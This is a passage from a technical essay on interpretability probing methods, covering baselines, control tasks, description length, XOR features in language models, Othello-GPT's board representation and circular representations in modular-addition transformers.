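These figures depend on the distribution of the inputs. If a dataset contains only the digits 0 to 4, the sum of two digits never reaches 10, so the sum modulo 10 equals the sum, and a linear probe on the input digits can recover it with an R² of 1.

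Carries are even easier to read from the inputs. The carry out of a column is 1 exactly when the numbers formed by the digits up to that column sum to at least the next power of ten. This is a threshold on a weighted sum of the digits, so a logistic probe that receives the digits can classify every carry correctly. Perfect accuracy on a carry is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed it. Accuracy on the column's output digit is more informative, because that digit is a modular sum.

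### What an MLP can compute for itself

An MLP probe can carry out the missing nonlinear step. It needs two hidden units for the maximum of two non-negative numbers and three for the modular sum:

max(a, b) = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b)

(a + b) mod p = ReLU(a + b) − p·ReLU(a + b − p + 1) + p·ReLU(a + b − p)

In the second formula, the last two terms together subtract p whenever a + b reaches p. The probe gap is then 0.25 for the maximum and 1 for the modular sum on a layer that holds only the plain values of the inputs. A layer that stored the modular sum in some nonlinear form could also have a gap of 1. We therefore can't determine from the gap alone whether the layer stores the modular sum or only the inputs, because the inputs determine every algorithmic feature.

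A gap is stronger evidence if the layer no longer contains both inputs. If an MLP probe can recover the maximum accurately but no probe, however flexible, can recover the smaller number, the network has probably discarded the smaller number, which it could not have done without comparing the two. So it is worth probing the same layer for the inputs too.

### Baselines from the inputs and from an untrained network

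The raw-input baseline is the score the same probe gets when given the task's inputs instead of the activations. If a linear probe scores well above this baseline on the activations, it could not have reached that score from the inputs alone, which suggests that the network has done some of the computation. For an MLP probe, the baseline is often close to 1, in which case a high score on the activations is little evidence that the network has computed the feature.

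Subtracting the baseline can also hide a real computation. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together, then taking the difference between their scores. If a layer holds only |a − b|, a linear probe for the maximum has an R² of 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the raw-input baseline. But a linear probe on a, b and |a − b| together reaches 1, so the layer supplies exactly the nonlinear part that the inputs lack.

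The random-initialisation baseline uses an untrained copy of the network. Even random layers move information between tokens and mix it nonlinearly, which can help a probe a great deal. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo, an early language model, with a version that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. A probe for parts of speech scored 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the random layers and 97.8% on the first trained layer. For grammatical dependencies, the scores were 80.9%, 90.3% and 94.0%. In both cases, the random layers gave more than two thirds of the first trained layer's improvement over the embeddings.

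For arithmetic, the random-network baseline matters most at tokens such as the equals sign, whose embedding contains no information about the operands. Attention with random weights still moves some of that information there, so chance is the wrong comparison for a probe's score. The baseline is limited, though, because a trained network may carry the inputs to the equals sign much more cleanly than a random one, which would raise an MLP probe's score even if the network had computed nothing from them.

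### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. The results for ELMo's first layer were:

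| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones, so its small advantage could easily come from memorising. Cutting the MLP to ten hidden units removes much of its ability to memorise and barely lowers its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

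The method does not carry over directly to arithmetic. Words recur between training and test data, so a probe that memorises their random tags can do well on the test, but pairs of numbers usually do not recur. If a researcher gives every pair (a, b) a random label and tests on new pairs, no probe can beat chance, and any probe that does well on the real task looks highly selective. That includes the three-unit MLP that computes a modular sum from stored inputs, because it applies a general rule and memorises nothing. A random label for each value of a would be a closer equivalent, but it would still measure only memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, states that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong a claim for algorithmic features.

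Shuffling the labels of a regression target has the same weakness. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares the error on the real targets with the average error on ten shuffled versions:

1 − (error on the real targets) / (error on shuffled targets)

If the error is squared error and the shuffled probe can do no better than guess the mean, this score is R². A layer that holds two numbers would still score 0.75 for their maximum.

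A control task can also penalise a good probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that queries a language model through prompts instead of training a separate classifier reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By the usual criterion, that small gap would make it the least selective probe tested, although another test in the paper pointed to the opposite. The paper questions the criterion's assumption that random labels cannot be learnable from the representation itself. If a representation makes each word's identity easy to read, any probe will learn random labels for words more easily.

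Control labels are most useful when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning let a model recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, which only a probe that detects position can predict. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detect more than position. For addition, one could similarly shuffle carry labels among problems with the same first operand.

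### Description length

Accuracy does not reflect how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov account for both by measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, using log₂K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. If the probe gave a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂p bits.

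For 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, a probe that stays at chance for the first 100 and then gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a total code length of 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. A probe that stays at chance for the first 500 and then does equally well has a total of about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the first found a regularity that took less data to learn.

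On ELMo's embedding layer, the MLP was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length gave the correct ranking, with a shorter code for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267), using a variant of the method that counts the probe's weights directly. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter description length for the real tags.

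Measuring code length rules out probes that succeed only through large size or large amounts of data. It is less effective against a probe that computes a simple function of stored inputs, since an MLP with two or three hidden units takes few bits to describe. The code length on the activations is therefore worth comparing with the code length on the raw inputs. If the network has done some of the computation, the labels should take fewer bits given the activations than given the inputs.

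### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether researchers should restrict probes at all. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a feature T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected log loss cannot fall below H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest estimate of H(T | R), however complex that probe is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the representation.

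Processing an input cannot add information about the feature, and if different inputs always produce different activations, no information is lost either. Every layer then holds as much information about the feature as the input does. The input fully determines an algorithmic feature, so every layer holds all the information needed to recover it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence and called the search for syntax in a model's embeddings "nonsensical" under their definition. They also acknowledged another view, that a network makes information easier to extract, and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

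Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, but the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative results to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data, so their estimates also depended on how easy the information was to extract.

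Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between the representation and the probe by splitting a probe's loss into parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The KL term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible predictions given the activation. A low loss can therefore reflect an informative representation or a probe that fits well. The gap between two probes reflects the form of the information rather than its amount. Both probes read the same activations, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels H(T) and I(T; R) and leaves only the difference between their KL terms.

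Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is nearly equivalent to the corresponding criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, which randomises the representation instead of the labels. Their experiments support this less strongly than their algebra does. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly, but the correlations may all be low because the measures are noisy.

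Hewitt and colleagues gave a more direct reply. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but only the decrypted version is of any use to a reader without the key. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. In its place they use a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract:

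I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where V is the family, such as all linear probes, and each H_V is the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach. Computation can create usable information. Two fair bits have one full bit of mutual information with their XOR but no linearly usable information about it. Once a layer adds the product of the bits, as in the earlier XOR example, the usable information rises to one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, where a highly nonlinear encoding has high mutual information with a quantity but little that a linear predictor can use.

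This answers the objection, but researchers still have to choose the family. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the choice should depend on the research question. Neuroscientists have long faced the problem of "decoding from the retina", in which a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify objects from retinal activity even though the retina does not recognise objects. An unrestricted probe can test whether a feature is predictable at all, and a linear probe can test whether a network has given it a simple structure. Ivanova and colleagues consider a linear probe only a rough way to test what the next layer can use, because most steps between layers are nonlinear.

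### An example from three-digit addition

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) compared linear, MLP and circular probes on small transformers that add three-digit numbers. Each model read the input numbers either as single tokens or digit by digit, and produced the answer in one of the same two forms, which gives four combinations. The models wrote numbers with the units digit first. The probes read the residual stream at the equals sign and predicted each digit of the answer.

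Which digits were linearly readable depended on how the model wrote its answer. In models that wrote one digit at a time, only the units digit, which they had to write next, was linearly readable at the equals sign. In models that wrote the whole number as one token, all three digits were readable by the last layer, though the units digit was less clear in models that also read whole numbers. The units digit is a modular sum, so the raw operands cannot explain a high score on it.

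The MLP probes gave similar results, with one exception. In models that read whole numbers but wrote single digits, the MLP probes predicted the tens and hundreds digits above chance in the second and third of the four layers. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this result to the capacity of the probe, which may have partly solved the addition itself. They note that the effect disappears in the last layer and that linear probes do not show it.

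Their explanation is plausible, but neither observation confirms it. A network that stored the digits nonlinearly for two layers and then dropped them would produce the same results. All 720 probes in this comparison read from trained models, so we can't compare the gain with scores from the raw operands or an untrained model.

In models that both read and write whole numbers, the MLP beats the linear probe on the units digit. Here Baeumel and colleagues interpret the gap in the opposite way, suggesting that these models may represent the digit nonlinearly. They also cite the models' low accuracy on the digit, 85.7%, as part of the explanation. Another reason to expect a gap is that the model's last step computes a linear score for each of 1,000 possible answers and picks the highest, and 100 of those answers share each units digit. Picking the highest score is nonlinear, so the units digit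 may need a nonlinear probe even though the scores are linear.

The circular probe failed on these models. Baeumel and colleagues reason that the models answer too accurately for the digits to be missing, and take the failure to mean that the models do not arrange the digits in a circle.

A second experiment separates computation from stored inputs more convincingly. When the models wrote the hundreds digit first, they had to compute any carry from columns they had not yet written. Linear accuracy on the tens digit rose from 0.12 to 0.69 in the last layer of models that read whole numbers and wrote digits, and from 0.11 to 0.29 in those that read and wrote digit by digit. The tens digit is the same function of the two operands in either output order, and a linear probe on the operands' plain values would score close to chance, so the increase suggests extra computation in the network.

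### XORs that the network has no use for

Even when a probe does not compute the feature itself, the network may have made the feature linearly readable without any apparent use for it. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tried to disprove a claim that language models linearly represent the XOR of features even when this has no obvious use, but ended up confirming it.

Marks used statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. He trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the full stop that ends each statement. The probes detected whether the speaker was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and even the XOR of the two, which has no natural meaning. In every case he tried, including XORs with the truth of the statement, he found a linear probe with perfect or nearly perfect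 held-out accuracy.

Nonlinear layers can produce such features as a by-product. Code two features as −1 and 1, and let one unit compute ReLU(a + b). Its output is 2 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which can be written as

ReLU(a + b) = ½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab

The term ab is the XOR with its sign reversed. A linear probe that also has access to a and b can subtract their contributions and recover the XOR exactly. Almost any unit that responds to a combination of two features includes this term, whatever the network uses the unit for.

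Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B to test whether random mixing is enough to make XORs of features readable, and took the results as evidence that it is not. But another researcher passed vectors of −1s and 1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections and found that XORs did become readable if the input repeated each feature across several coordinates. The two results are compatible if a trained model represents its features with a lot of redundancy and shuffling the weights destroys that redundancy.

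Marks favoured the explanation that the XOR becomes readable as a by-product of useful computation. Combining "first name Michael" with "last name Jordan" is useful to a model, and computing this AND also makes the XOR readable. For unrelated features such as "Alice" and "not", many other features may each correlate slightly with their combination, and a probe can add up these weak signals. Others suggested that attention heads writing one feature have less capacity for another, so the vector for a feature changes slightly depending on what else is present. Later work on a toy network trained to compute ANDs supports the by-product view, because the same units made every other logical function of the two inputs linearly readable.

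The effect varies in strength. In an attempt to repeat it on a different model, with the sentiment of product reviews as one of the features, linear probes reached over 90% accuracy on each feature but no more than 75% on their XOR. A linear classifier can reach 75% from the two bits alone. The number of XORs an activation can hold is also limited. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making every XOR of n independent features linearly readable takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, too few for all the XORs of 25 features.

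Unwanted XORs can mislead a probe for a simpler feature. If b never changes in the training data, a probe for a may rely equally on a and a XOR b, and its accuracy drops to chance when b changes. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones. The XORs also accounted for less of the variation in the activations than the features they combine. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. This may be why probes usually generalise better than in this worst case.

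When a linear probe finds an algorithmic feature, it helps to probe the same layer for similar quantities that the task does not need. In a network trained on addition, one such quantity is whether the tens digit of the first number and the hundreds digit of the second differ in parity. The raw-input baseline for this XOR is zero, and adding column by column never requires it. If the probe recovers the XOR as well as it recovers the units digit of the answer, the network may just be mixing its inputs in many ways.

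## Can the choice of label make a linear feature look nonlinear?

A probe gap depends on the label as well as the activations. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The researchers who first studied it concluded that it stores the board nonlinearly, but others later removed the probe gap by changing the labels.

### The original result

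Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of that player's discs. All trapped discs change colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input contained only the moves, not the board. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that open with C5, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

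To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained linear probes and MLP probes with one hidden layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rates after five of the eight layers.

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained | 26.7% | 27.6% | 28.3% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
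| Linear | Trained | 21.9% | 20.4% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| MLP | Untrained | 25.5% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| MLP | Trained | 11.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

After layer 7, the probe gap is 20.5 percentage points in the trained network and 2.5 in the untrained one. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 points.

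Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They picked a disc and used gradient descent to change the network's activations until the MLP probe's output switched to the opposite colour. If the network relies on its record of the board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the edited board. They counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top N predictions and any legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

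The network clearly had some record of the board. Li and colleagues concluded that this record was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes finding the first clue in a single neuron. On black's turns, the neuron responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black. On white's turns, it responded to the opposite colours. In both cases, the player about to move has a disc on E2 and the opponent has one on D1, so the player can legally move to the next square past D1 on that diagonal if it is empty.

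Nanda then trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were nearly perfect, and their weights were nearly the negatives of each other.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. A single linear probe could then decode the board on every turn. The table shows the accuracy they report for each probe.

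| After layer | Linear, black/white | MLP, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 74.4% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

(The paper numbers the mine/yours results from layer 0. That must mean the activations after the first layer, because the token embedding before it holds only the latest move and could not give 90.9%.)

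With mine/yours labels, the linear probe does better at every layer than the MLP did with black/white labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained both probes on the original network with each set of labels. With black/white labels, the linear probe scored 74.5% and the MLP 89.2%, a gap of 14.7 points. With mine/yours labels, the linear probe scored 98.6% and the MLP 98.5%.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second linear copy of the board by deleting the probe's directions from the activations and training a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper takes as proof that there is no second copy. But 33% is oddly low. Unless the test squares were balanced between the three classes, a probe with no information could do better by always predicting "empty".

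### Why the black/white probe fails

For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of the two:

| Player to move | t | Disc | m | Colour | c = mt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | mine | 1 | black | 1 |
| Black | 1 | yours | −1 | white | −1 |
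| White | −1 | mine | 1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | yours | −1 | black | 1 |

This is the XOR pattern again, so a linear probe cannot recover c from m and t. On black's turns c equals m, and on white's turns it equals −m, so a linear probe works on either set of turns alone. If a single linear probe is trained on both sets, the opposite weights cancel. An MLP can recover c because it can compute the XOR.

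The linear probe's accuracy of about 75% comes mostly from empty squares. The board holds 5 discs after the first move and 63 after the 59th, so on average 34 of the 64 squares are occupied and 47% are empty. A probe that classifies every empty square correctly and assigns disc colours at random would be right about 73% of the time (0.47 + 0.53/2). Li and colleagues' linear probe reached the same accuracy after the first layer of the untrained network.

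Garg also measured how accurately one can predict the board from who placed each disc and when, without working out any flips. This gives 80% accuracy for black/white labels, more than the linear probe achieves, so the linear probe's score is no evidence that the network computes flips. For mine/yours labels, the same information gives 81%, far below the linear probe's 98.6%.

The formula c = mt also explains why the original edits worked. The derivative of mt with respect to m is t, so gradient descent towards "black" raises m on black's turns and lowers it on white's. Li and colleagues were probably editing the linear feature without knowing it. Their experiment was good evidence that the network uses a record of the board, but it could not show whether that record was linear.

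### How to test a label

Before calling a feature nonlinear, a researcher can split the data by another known variable, such as whose turn it is, and train a separate linear probe on each part. If these probes succeed but a single probe trained on all the data fails, the researcher can compare the separate probes' weights. Opposite weights suggest that the network stores the XOR of the label and the splitting variable, so the researcher can then train a single probe on all the data to predict that XOR. If the weights are unrelated, the network may store the quantity in different directions in the two cases, and no simple relabelling will make a single linear probe work on all the data.

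Splitting the data can also make a task too easy. Suppose a layer stores only two input bits, a and b. When a is 0, a XOR b equals b, and when a is 1, it equals 1 − b. Two linear probes, one for each value of a, would therefore be perfect, with opposite weights, even though the network has not computed the XOR. Similarly, when the first number is fixed, a modular sum depends only on the second. The raw-input baseline therefore has to use the same split or the same new labels as the probe, as Garg's 81% baseline does.

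We can also look for better labels by asking which variables an efficient algorithm would use. In Othello, the legal moves stay the same if the colours of all the discs and the player to move are swapped. A network that represents discs as "mine" or "yours" can therefore use one set of rules for both players, instead of the two sets it would need if it represented them as black or white.

The same could happen in sorting. Imagine a network that sorts numbers in ascending or descending order, depending on an instruction. A linear probe for whether the first number is larger might fail because the network instead stores whether the two numbers need to be swapped, which is the XOR of "the first number is larger" and "the instruction is to sort in descending order".

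A probe's mistakes can also show how the label differs from the network's own feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, recommend looking at precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. High recall with low precision can mean that the network's feature is broader than the label, and the reverse can mean that it is narrower. For example, suppose the only relevant feature in a layer marks columns whose two digits add up to at least 9, because such a column might produce a carry. If the label is "the digits add up to at least 10", a probe that reads this feature finds every true case (100% recall), but only 45 of the 55 digit pairs it marks are correct (82% precision). Low precision can also mean that the neurons respond to several unrelated things.

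### Can relabelling rescue any linear hypothesis?

If researchers may change the label whenever a linear probe fails, it is hard to see what evidence could count against linearity. Any direction w in activation space defines a quantity w·h, which a linear probe can read perfectly. In their survey, Lee and colleagues similarly object to redefining features after a test has failed.

Nanda and colleagues accept that the choice of label is partly subjective. They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

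The best reply is that a new label should also predict what happens when researchers change the activations. If the network stores "mine", adding the "mine" direction should turn a disc black on black's turns and white on white's. Nanda and colleagues added their probe's directions to the residual stream and measured the errors in the same way as Li and colleagues:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent on the MLP probe | Adding a linear direction |
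|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector works at least as well as the more complicated method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also changed the network's predictions by editing a linear representation of the board, though only at certain layers.

These experiments can also help compare labels. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe identifies which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of up to 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore seems to use this feature too, but the evidence is weaker than for "mine" and "yours".

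It also helps if someone predicts the result. According to Nanda, Chris Olah predicted before the relabelling that the MLP probe was computing the board from simpler linear features. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

Even successful labels may leave out some of the structure. The usual linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state. The score for a square being in a given state is

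rᵀB(h)f

where B(h) is a matrix that depends linearly on the activation h. This probe also reaches 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. For any given square and state, the score is still a linear function of h, so the result does not contradict the earlier one. It suggests that the 192 directions are built from a smaller set of shared parts.

Edits with either kind of probe brought the errors close to zero, even when an edit changed several squares at once. However, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tried ten strengths for each edit and adjusted them separately for each test case, so a single fixed strength might do worse.

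A label can also pass the probing test and fail the intervention test. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) trained networks on simplified versions of Othello. In one version, discs never flip and players place them next to existing ones. A single probe can read the board at every step of this game, but adding the probe's directions does not reliably change the network's predictions. In standard Othello, every editing method tested in the paper worked.

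This matters more for language models, where Marks found that linear probes can recover many XORs that have no obvious use. Probes for both the original and the new label might succeed, and we could not tell from their accuracy which label the network uses. Othello-GPT is a simpler case because the black/white probe fails.

Intervention tests provide little evidence if researchers may use any nonlinear function to match activations to labels. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. They confirmed this on untrained language models with a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. After edits made through a nonlinear map, the models' outputs matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time. Sutter and colleagues note that the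 problem does not arise if the map has to be linear. The edits by Nanda and colleagues meet this condition, since they only add one of the probe's directions to the activations.

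## Are remainders and other cyclic quantities stored on circles?

Remainders, days of the week and months all repeat after a fixed number of steps. If we number the days of the week from 1 to 7, the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between consecutive days, so it may be a poor label for what a network stores. A position on a circle has no such jump. The clearest examples of how a network can compute with circles are small transformers trained on modular addition.

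### Modular addition in a small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also learned to answer the rest correctly. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its algorithm from the weights and activations.

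The network turns each number a into an angle 2πka/p, where p is 113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go once around the circle in order. With k = 14, each number lies 14/113 of a turn beyond the one before. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn changes nothing, the result is automatically a remainder. Writing w for 2πk/p, the algorithm has three steps:

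1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers compute cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output step gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The second step needs a nonlinearity because it multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b. The third step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer c.

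With a single frequency, neighbouring answers get almost the same score. The correct one scores 1 and the next best scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

After the feed-forward layer's nonlinearity, the cosines and sines of w(a + b) can be read linearly from the activations. The output step uses the activations along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the expected wave explains 93% to 98% of the variance along each direction. The network must have computed these waves, because a linear probe on the raw inputs scores zero for them, as it does for the modular sum itself. The network also depends on these waves. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies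 slightly improved it.

The frequencies a network learns seem largely accidental. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights of a two-layer network determine which frequency each neuron learns.

For modular multiplication, researchers at first found no such simple pattern, because the networks appeared to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of angles. When p is prime, every remainder except 0 is a power of the same number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two remainders means adding their exponents. For instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. If the angles are based on the exponents instead of the remainders, only a few frequencies remain. A circular probe for the exponent would find this circle even though a probe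 for the remainder itself could miss it.

### Clocks and pizzas

In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them. The average is the point

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 3 and 8 + 9 both give 5, but their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, at half past two and half past eight. Pairs with the same answer therefore lie along a line through the centre, like points in two opposite slices of a pizza.

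To bring the opposite slices together, the network has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the method's weakness. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

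Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with fixed, uniform attention (Model A) with an ordinary one (Model B), both trained on addition modulo 59. They used three kinds of evidence to tell the algorithms apart:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's gradients with respect to a and b | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| "Distance irrelevance": near 0 if the correct answer's score depends on a − b | 0.17 | 0.85 |
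| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

In Model A, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the outputs from a single circle, compared with 75.4% for the clock formula.

A probe for cos(w(a + b)) should give different results on the two algorithms. Once a clock has multiplied the embeddings, a linear probe could recover this wave exactly. In a pizza, the averaged embeddings are a function of a plus a function of b, so a linear probe has an R² of 0. A quadratic probe would reach 2/3, because squaring the coordinates doubles the angle but leaves an unwanted factor of cos²(w(a − b)/2). Even after the nonlinearity, a linear probe's R² would be 8/π², or about 0.81, if the layer holds only the pizza's product. The corresponding figures for the network Nanda and colleagues studied are at least 0.93, which fits a clock better.

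Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They examined the inputs to the first ReLU in 703 trained networks. Almost every neuron's input was a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. In networks of both supposed types, the neurons that shared a frequency formed the pizza's disc. This was true even of a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, where two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that clock and pizza neurons behave alike.

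The disagreement is partly about which part of the network to examine. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely mainly on the inputs to the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues mostly measured outputs and gradients. Networks could have the same kind of first-layer inputs and still differ in how strongly their outputs depend on a − b. A simple test would be to fit a linear probe for cos(w(a + b)) just before the first ReLU. Its R² should be near 1 for a true clock and near 0 for a disc.

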